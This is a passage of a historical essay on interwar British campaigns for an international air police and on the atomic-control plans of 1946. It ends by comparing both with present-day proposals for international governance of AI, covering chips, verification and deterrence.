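Mander withdrew the motion without a vote and claimed that Eden had declared himself "a supporter of the idea". When Davies opened his own debate in the Lords on 11 April 1934, he said the government was willing to consider a force, though not yet to support it. Eden had not promised this, and had said he would vote against the motion if it came to a division.

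Davies told the Lords that "successive British Governments" were the great obstacle. They had rejected the two treaties of 1923 and 1924 and then, he said, two French proposals for an international force (Hansard). Cecil suggested asking the French for a detailed scheme, which would at least have shown whether the practical difficulties could be overcome. The Spectator (1934) commented that nothing definite could have come of the debate but that such discussions had "a certain value".

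The government did not ask anyone to draw up a scheme. For more than a year ministers answered questions by referring MPs to Eden's speech. In March 1934 Mander asked whether the government's technical advisers had studied how Britain might take part in a force. The government replied only that it had nothing to add, and another member asked whether the policemen would need dinner jackets (Hansard (1934)). A year later Mander asked MacDonald for a committee to study the French plan. MacDonald replied that a committee "would not serve any useful purpose" (Hansard (1935)). Ministers were entitled to think the scheme impractical, but they kept citing unsolved technical problems while declining to have anyone try to solve them.

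### The Air League

Outside Parliament, the Air League of the British Empire, which lobbied for British air power, campaigned against the air police. It said little about disarmament at first but became more aggressive after J.A. Chamier took over as secretary general in 1933. It argued that Article 16 already allowed the League to use force, and that the so-called police would be "a plain military force armed with weapons of immense power". Its magazine, *Air Review*, published a cartoon of a glum pacifist pasting up a poster that invited people to join the international air force and bomb the world.

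Davies replied in the same magazine that Manchuria had shown the existing threat of sanctions to be ineffective. Noel Baker noted that the Air League called bombing "humane and effective" when the RAF did it on imperial frontiers, but "the most feared and hated means of warfare" when the League of Nations might do it. The criticism was fair, although his own side had the opposite problem of explaining why bombing would become acceptable under the League.

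Noel Baker later blamed "air interests" for much of the failure of air disarmament. *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain* is more cautious and finds that the Air League could not claim to have directly influenced any particular government decision. The League gave the Air Ministry some evidence of public backing, but the ministry already preferred a strong national bomber force and hardly needed persuading. Not everyone connected with the League was hostile. Norman Thwaites, formerly one of its leading figures, who had links to the far right, wrote a pamphlet for Davies's Society.

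### What the public supported

Support for an international air police grew, and by 1935, after years of internal argument, the League of Nations Union was backing the idea. Labour's manifesto for the November 1935 election promised to seek the abolition of all national air forces and the creation of an international one. But the National Government was returned with a majority of about 250.

The campaigners' best evidence of public opinion was the Peace Ballot of 1934–35, which the Union organised. Of the roughly 11 million people who took part, 86.6 per cent thought other nations should use economic measures to stop an aggressor, and 58.7 per cent supported military measures if necessary. Abolishing national military aircraft by agreement was also very popular. But the ballot had no question on whether the League should have its own police force or air force. Voters who supported military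 measures might have been thinking of the Royal Navy acting with the French fleet, which the Covenant already permitted, and those who supported abolishing military aircraft might have wanted nobody to have bombers, including the League.

In a message dated 22 January 1935, Davies told the ballot's Welsh workers that the vote would help to decide whether the League was "to become an International Authority, or merely a Debating Society". Lawry presents this as Davies's interpretation of the results, but people were still filling in their papers at the time, and the organisers did not announce the results until months later.

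### Abyssinia and after

In October 1935 Italy invaded Abyssinia, and the League imposed economic sanctions that left out oil. In December it emerged that the Foreign Secretary, Sir Samuel Hoare, had secretly agreed with France to offer Italy much of the country. Mander's second motion was scheduled for 18 December, the day Hoare resigned. Hansard (1935) shows that it was a motion calling only for "serious consideration" of an international police force and an equity tribunal, although Lawry describes it as a bill to create the force.

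Mander offered better examples this time. An international force had kept order in the Saar during the vote on returning to Germany, and by all accounts had done it well. He also pointed out that nobody knew whether the French fleet would help if Italy attacked the British fleet over sanctions. He took this uncertainty as proof that the League needed forces that could act without a government's permission.

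Cranborne, now a Foreign Office minister, gave the government's answer. Italy had mobilised nearly a million men, he said, and Germany was forming an army of half a million. An international force would have to be stronger than any of these, and a small neutral country such as Switzerland might not have room for it. Anyone who asked the powers to disband their forces and trust an international one would look like "an amiable lunatic" or someone with a dark motive. He thought the technical problems could be solved in the end, but the will to peace was missing, and new machinery without it would be "a body without a spirit". This was a better objection than most of Eden's, because the League had just shown that it could organise sanctions quickly but that its leading members would not risk making them effective. Mander withdrew this motion too, so the Commons never voted on either.

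Italy gave notice that it was leaving the League in December 1937, not in 1935 as Lawry writes, so it was still a member throughout the period when the League applied sanctions against it. If an international force had existed in 1935, Italy would have been both the aggressor and one of the force's owners.

The Society's British section needed a new president after Gladstone died in April 1935. Lord Crewe, a senior Liberal, preferred a lesser role, and in May 1936 the post went to Winston Churchill, who was out of office and pressing the government to rearm faster. Davies promised him that the Society would "work loyally under your leadership". In July Churchill endorsed its programme in his first address as president, and the Society asked him to take a resolution on League reform to Eden, now Foreign Secretary. In November it agreed to join an Albert Hall rally for the "Defence of Freedom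 and Peace", which Churchill had helped to organise and which was meant to speed up rearmament.

Historians disagree about how much Churchill believed in the programme. *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain* quotes Michael Pugh, who finds little evidence that the presidency was more to Churchill than a "rostrum on which to espouse war preparations". Lawry replies that if Churchill had only wanted to exploit the League, he could have joined the much less demanding Union, which he never did. Churchill's interest in the subject also predated 1936, since he had regretted in 1929 that the League did not control air power. But he could believe in an international force as a distant aim and still spend his time demanding more aircraft for the RAF, which is roughly what he did.

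Davies moved the same way. Writing in the *Western Mail* in March 1938, he called Mussolini the "Sawdust Caesar" and, after Germany annexed Austria, called Hitler "the Bandit Dictator". In the Lords in June 1939, he called for a Ministry of Supply to speed up arms production and for an alliance with the Soviet Union, although five years earlier he had insisted that his proposed police force would be different from an alliance.

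Lawry argues that the Society mattered because it gave Churchill and other opponents of appeasement a platform, and because it shows that Churchill was never as isolated in the 1930s as popular accounts suggest. The claim about his isolation is well supported, since the Society put him in the company of Attlee and Sir Archibald Sinclair, Samuel's successor as Liberal leader, when he was estranged from the leaders of his own party. The Society's importance as a platform is harder to establish. Churchill was demanding faster rearmament before he joined, and other critics of the government also wanted a Ministry of Supply. Nor did membership commit anyone to rearmament, since Attlee's party continued to vote against the annual defence estimates until 1937. Lawry himself concedes that the Society failed to change British policy and that Davies's books had little direct effect on political debate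 when he needed them to.

Davies never gave up the original plan. In *The New Commonwealth*, an article that a New Zealand newspaper printed in May 1939, he claimed that the Society had members in 51 countries and again called for an equity tribunal and an international police force. He recommended Esperanto as the force's language because he thought recruits could learn it in less than six weeks. The article did not mention aircraft. He wrote that League members should pool their money, trade and arms against any aggressor, but the only great powers still in the League were Britain, France and the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union signed a pact with Germany that August.

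## From aircraft to atomic bombs to AI: Zaidi's account and its uses

The outbreak of war in September 1939 stopped the campaign for an international air police for only a few years. By 1944 British and American planners were discussing a United Nations air force, and after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 internationalists turned to atomic energy. Waqar Zaidi, in *Technological Internationalism and World Order* (2021), treats these campaigns as a single story. He argues that the response to the atomic bomb grew out of earlier thinking about aircraft, whereas previous historians of atomic control had generally begun with the bomb and the scientists who built it.

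### Using the bomber instead of banning it

The internationalists Zaidi studies proposed to hand aircraft to an international organisation, which would run the airlines and use the bombers against aggressors. They did not try to ban aviation, because they thought nobody could halt its spread and they wanted airlines to tie countries together through trade and travel. Zaidi calls the underlying belief "technological internationalism". Its supporters argued that modern machines made a new world order necessary and, together with the experts who understood them, at last made it possible.

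This helps explain why people who dreaded bombing wanted a bomber force. Zaidi connects it with liberal militarism, the preference of liberal states for advanced weapons over mass armies. Such weapons were expected to reduce casualties, and a country that relied on them would not have to militarise its society. Davies's plan fits the description well, since it reserved the newest weapons for the international force and left older ones to national troops.

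The word "police" made the bombing easier to accept. Internationalists argued that a force acting under international law would no more be fighting a war than a constable who uses force against a burglar. They also drew on ideas about civilisation and barbarism that were familiar from the empire. Wintringham objected to the word "police" in the 1930s, so Zaidi is not reading a modern suspicion back into the period. The police would have stopped aggressors and regulated the technology itself, for instance by catching a state that was arming its airliners.

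Internationalists had specialists in mind to run these schemes. *Controlling Scientific War* describes how Noel Baker and Davies came to see disarmament as a technical project that needed experts in weapons or international relations. This view suited the specialists, who, as Zaidi notes, were promoting themselves as well as their machines. They could point to bodies such as the International Labour Office, where experts were already dealing with problems that crossed borders.

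On this account, internationalists applied the same ideas to atomic energy after August 1945. The best evidence concerns Britain, where Zaidi's chapter *A Blessing in Disguise* (2021) finds that the New Commonwealth Society and the United Nations Association did more to spread proposals for atomic control than the scientists' associations that earlier histories emphasised. There was some continuity in the United States too. Zaidi's index lists the internationalists James Shotwell and Clark Eichelberger under both the international air force and the control of atomic energy.

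The case for aviation's influence is weaker for the American government's own plans. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to support international control in 1944 because he knew about the bomb project, and he did not need the example of aviation to fear an arms race. David Lilienthal, who helped to lead the most important American study, had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public corporation that owned dams and power stations. The Authority seems at least as likely a model for an international atomic corporation as Griffin's World Airways. Zaidi's own *A Battle for Atomic Internationalism* (2021) describes a contest between scientists, world federalists and older peace organisations, each with its own scheme. Aviation was probably one influence among several.

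### Fear or enthusiasm

Holman explains the air police differently. In his account, belief in the knock-out blow made the idea seem necessary, belief that nations would give up some sovereignty made it seem practical, and the idea could flourish only when people held both beliefs.

The late 1930s fit this explanation well. People still feared bombing, but hardly anyone still expected the powers to cooperate. In 1937 the novelist Aldous Huxley found it "inconceivable" that French and Germans, or Americans and Japanese, would man such a force together. Even Charlton decided after the Munich agreement of 1938 that the force would take five or seven years to become efficient, and called for faster British rearmament instead. In 1941 George Orwell granted that sensible men had long agreed with H.G. Wells about world control of the air, but asked how anyone was to get it when none of the five great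 military powers would submit to it.

Zaidi (2021), in *The Shape of Things to Come*, replies that the proposals were "not simply" a response to German aviation or the fear of bombing. He thinks they also expressed a national enthusiasm for flying and confidence in British science and air power. The international lawyer Simon Chesterman (2025) discusses Zaidi's book in his review essay *Silicon Sovereigns*. He largely accepts Zaidi's account but draws attention to the national interests within it. He notes that many early plans for a global force relied on the armed services of particular countries, notably the proposer's own, under an international flag.

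The wartime revival of interest in an international air force supports Zaidi's explanation. By 1944 bombing had failed to make either Britain or Germany surrender, yet interest was growing again, including in the United States, which had little to fear from enemy bombers. Holman attributes the revival to the coming Allied victory and the obvious importance of aircraft, which are reasons for confidence more than fear. His emphasis on fear better fits what came next, when German V-weapons and then the atomic bomb made the knock-out blow plausible again. The two explanations are compatible, since Zaidi does not deny that fear mattered, but neither quite accounts for Davies, who asked for an international police force in 1919 without mentioning aircraft.

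### The air force in the United Nations Charter

Supporters of a United Nations air force had mixed motives. Zaidi's *Air Power for a United Nations* (2021) finds that its American supporters included believers in international law and a lobby that wanted peacetime work for an aviation industry the war had enlarged. In Britain, many hoped that their country would police the world with the United States or gain influence over an integrated Europe. Davies died in June 1944, two months before the Allies met at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington to design the United Nations.

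That year the American Society of International Law discussed an international air force that could provide "an effective spearpoint for police action". According to Chesterman, enthusiasm for a truly international force had faded by the time of Dumbarton Oaks. The Soviet delegation raised the possibility of one, but the conference settled on national contingents, which members would supply to the Security Council under special agreements.

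This became Article 43 of the United Nations Charter. Under Article 45, members were to keep "national air-force contingents for combined international enforcement action" immediately available so that the organisation could act urgently. Zaidi (2021), in *Technological Internationalism*, a short piece for his publisher's blog, says that the article incorporated the earlier proposals for a world organisation with its own air force. That is generous, because the squadrons would have remained national, as in Cecil's plan of 1922, and a government could still have refused to send them. Davies and Noel Baker had spent years arguing for something stronger.

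Even the weaker scheme depended on agreements under Article 43, and no member has ever concluded one. A Military Staff Committee, made up of the chiefs of staff of the Security Council's five permanent members or their representatives, was responsible for planning the forces. The Soviet Union wanted each of the five to contribute equal forces, but the others did not. In 1948 the committee, which still meets, reported that it could not complete its work.

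Holman blames the Cold War, which was certainly the immediate cause. But the Charter also gave each permanent member a veto, so the Council could never have sent the contingents against any of the countries most able to start a world war. The veto ruled out Davies's first principle, superiority over every possible enemy, before the Cold War began.

### Who would own, inspect and punish

Supporters of international control of atomic energy went further than Article 45 by wanting an international body to own the technology. Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on the governance of AI, studied the years from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about later technologies. Their paper, *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), sets out the main proposals.

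In January 1946 the American Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and Lilienthal. A group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote its plan. They assumed inspection alone would not be enough, so they proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own the world's uranium and other raw materials for bombs, and only it could carry out dangerous work. Countries could still run power stations, using fuel that the authority had "denatured" so that nobody could make bombs from it. The consultants wrongly believed this was technically possible.

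The government chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present its policy to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. He changed the plan in ways that favoured private business and made it tougher on violators, and presented his version in June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with a very different plan.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal, March 1946 | Baruch, June 1946 | Gromyko, June 1946 |
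|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns | The authority owns all mines, refineries and dangerous plants | The authority owns or manages only activities dangerous to world security; private firms mine and refine | States keep their facilities but may not make or use atomic weapons |
| Who inspects | The authority licenses and inspects civilian plants | The authority does, beginning with a survey of raw materials | A committee under the Security Council checks compliance |
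| Who punishes | No special penalties; plants are spread among countries so that no state gains too much if the system collapses | The United Nations, swiftly and without a veto, possibly by atomic attack | Each state under its own law; the veto remains |
| When America disarms | In stages, once the authority exists | In stages, at the end of the process | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |

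Baruch's version is the closest to Davies's because it combined international ownership with overwhelming punishment and no national veto. Zaidi describes related proposals for an international air police armed with atomic bombs.

As at Geneva, the two sides also disagreed over who should take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its resources at the start, while the United States still had its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could have abandoned the plan partway through after giving up very little. Gromyko wanted the United States to disarm at once and trust the Soviet Union to obey a treaty with hardly any enforcement. Baruch concentrated on abolishing the formal veto, which Zaidi and Dafoe think was probably worthless. The only real sanction against a great power that broke the agreement was the threat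 of war, with or without a vote.

In December 1946 ten members of the commission supported the American proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. By then both superpowers were negotiating mainly for propaganda, and they had continued their bomb programmes throughout the talks. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

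Lilienthal became the first chairman of the American Atomic Energy Commission and later decided that the whole approach had been a mistake. In lectures at Princeton in February 1963, a few months after the Cuban missile crisis, he said that he and others had followed "a myth". Because the bomb was so powerful, he said, they had assumed that the answer to it had to be equally sweeping. They became obsessed with "a Single Solution for the Atom" and treated difficult questions of foreign policy, military policy and human relations as one problem. Zaidi, who opens his book with these lectures, thinks Lilienthal exaggerated how uniform the proposals had been.

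Lilienthal's criticism still applies to most of them, and to Davies's plan. Later events partly support it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 did come into force, but it was much less ambitious than the Baruch Plan because it let the existing nuclear powers keep their bombs. According to work by Boudreaux and colleagues, summarised in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading.

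### Who connects this history with AI

Zaidi's book says almost nothing about AI. Its index has a single entry for the subject, at page 247, the last page of the text. In one sentence there, Chesterman reports, Zaidi writes that AI, like aviation and atomic energy, offers economic growth, arms races and "possibly the extinction of the human race". The index entry for dual-use technology refers readers to "convertibility", the interwar term.

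Zaidi and Dafoe make the connection deliberately, but their subject is the atomic bomb. They include aviation in a list of other technologies that governments have tried to regulate, and suggest in a footnote that efforts to control it "may be" the next best analogy. They warn that the Baruch Plan is a single case, that one large shock could have changed its outcome, and that readers should learn from how people behaved and not just from the plan's failure.

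As a second case, the air police supports at least one of their lessons, that governments may adopt radical proposals when a technology seems spectacularly disruptive and ordinary politics is in crisis, as France did in 1932. But if Zaidi is right that the atomic proposals grew out of the aviation ones, the two failures are not independent and may show only that one group of people with one set of ideas failed twice.

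Chesterman had proposed an international AI agency in 2021 and later worked as principal researcher for the United Nations' advisory body on AI. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, he uses Zaidi's history to explain why people keep suggesting that international experts should govern a powerful technology, but he doubts that such proposals will succeed. The Secretary-General backed the idea of an AI watchdog in 2023, but in the Global Digital Compact, adopted in 2024, member states did not mention an agency and asked only for a proposal for an office to coordinate the United Nations' existing work.

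Hatz reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, is hard to detect and is developed by private companies. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the differences are large, because it can show why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a reasonable defence of studying the history, but it does not make any particular proposal more likely to work.

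### How far the comparison holds

Both earlier campaigns misjudged how easily people could separate civil from military uses. In the 1930s people expected airliners to make good bombers, but they mostly did not. In 1946 Oppenheimer's group wrongly thought it could make reactor fuel useless for bombs. The first mistake made international ownership look more necessary than it was, and the second made a limited form of it look safer than it was. Civil and military uses are even harder to separate in AI, because the same model that writes software can look for weaknesses in it without being converted first. Chesterman adds that nuclear energy depends on a well-defined set of techniques and on materials found only in certain places, while "AI" covers a vast range of uses.

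Fear of the bomber also went beyond the evidence, whereas everyone had seen what an atomic bomb did to a city. AI is closer to the bomber of 1932 in this respect. Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021 that its accident risks seemed subtle, theoretical or even fantastic to many people, and no event since then has demonstrated the dangers of AI as Hiroshima demonstrated those of the atomic bomb. But the history does not show that such fears are foolish. Groves was wrong about the aircraft of 1940, but within a few years of the Blitz a single bomber could destroy most of a city.

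Aviation is a better guide than nuclear technology to the problem of private ownership in AI. Governments paid for and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, so they could at least offer to give it up. Companies built aircraft and ran airlines in the 1930s, and Griffin's World Airways would have had to take over their machines and aerodromes. The problem is larger with AI. In 2022, industry released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models, according to Stanford University figures that Chesterman cites. Organisations such as the United Nations deal mainly with states and often resist giving companies a direct role. The General Assembly's first resolution on AI, in March 2024, only encouraged the private sector to obey the law.

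Verification was a weak point in every scheme. Noel Baker's detachments would at least have been watching airliners, which are hard to hide because they are large and have to land. Uranium mines and refineries are also hard to hide. Software is easier to hide, so much of the work that Hatz reviews concentrates on advanced chips, which play the part uranium played in 1946. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), for example, would have a group of states regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits and restrict supplies to countries that stayed outside. Such a scheme can work only as long as powerful AI needs chips that few companies can make. Oppenheimer's group concluded that ownership was necessary because inspection was not enough, but an owner would still need inspectors to find undeclared plants.

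The biggest difference is what the controlling body would do with the technology. Davies's authority would have bombed people, and under Baruch's plan a violator might have faced atomic attack. Most proposals for AI follow more modest models. Hatz mentions the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants but has no weapons, and CERN, the European physics laboratory, which does research and has no policing role. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) do rely on force, but it would be held by individual states, the kind of arrangement Davies wanted to replace. Under their scheme, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, rival states would deter one another from seeking dominance through superintelligent AI by threatening to attack the infrastructure it needed.

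Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) come closer to the older plans. According to Hatz, they revive the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of international control and argue that new technologies may need governance on that scale, while admitting that it would require states to give up a great deal of sovereignty and has no modern precedent. Any such body would first have to persuade the countries that were behind in the technology. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) warn that a plan that preserves one nation's lead will look unfair to its rivals, as the Baruch Plan did to the Soviet Union.

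An international AI authority would also have to stay ahead of anyone who refused to join. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that nuclear weapons add little more strategic value once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, and they see no such limit for AI. The authority might therefore, like Charlton's air force, have to grow faster than its largest rival. If it did stay ahead, it would hold the most powerful AI whether or not its founders had meant it to police anyone, and member states would need some way to make it obey them. Davies never explained how member states would make his air force obey them.
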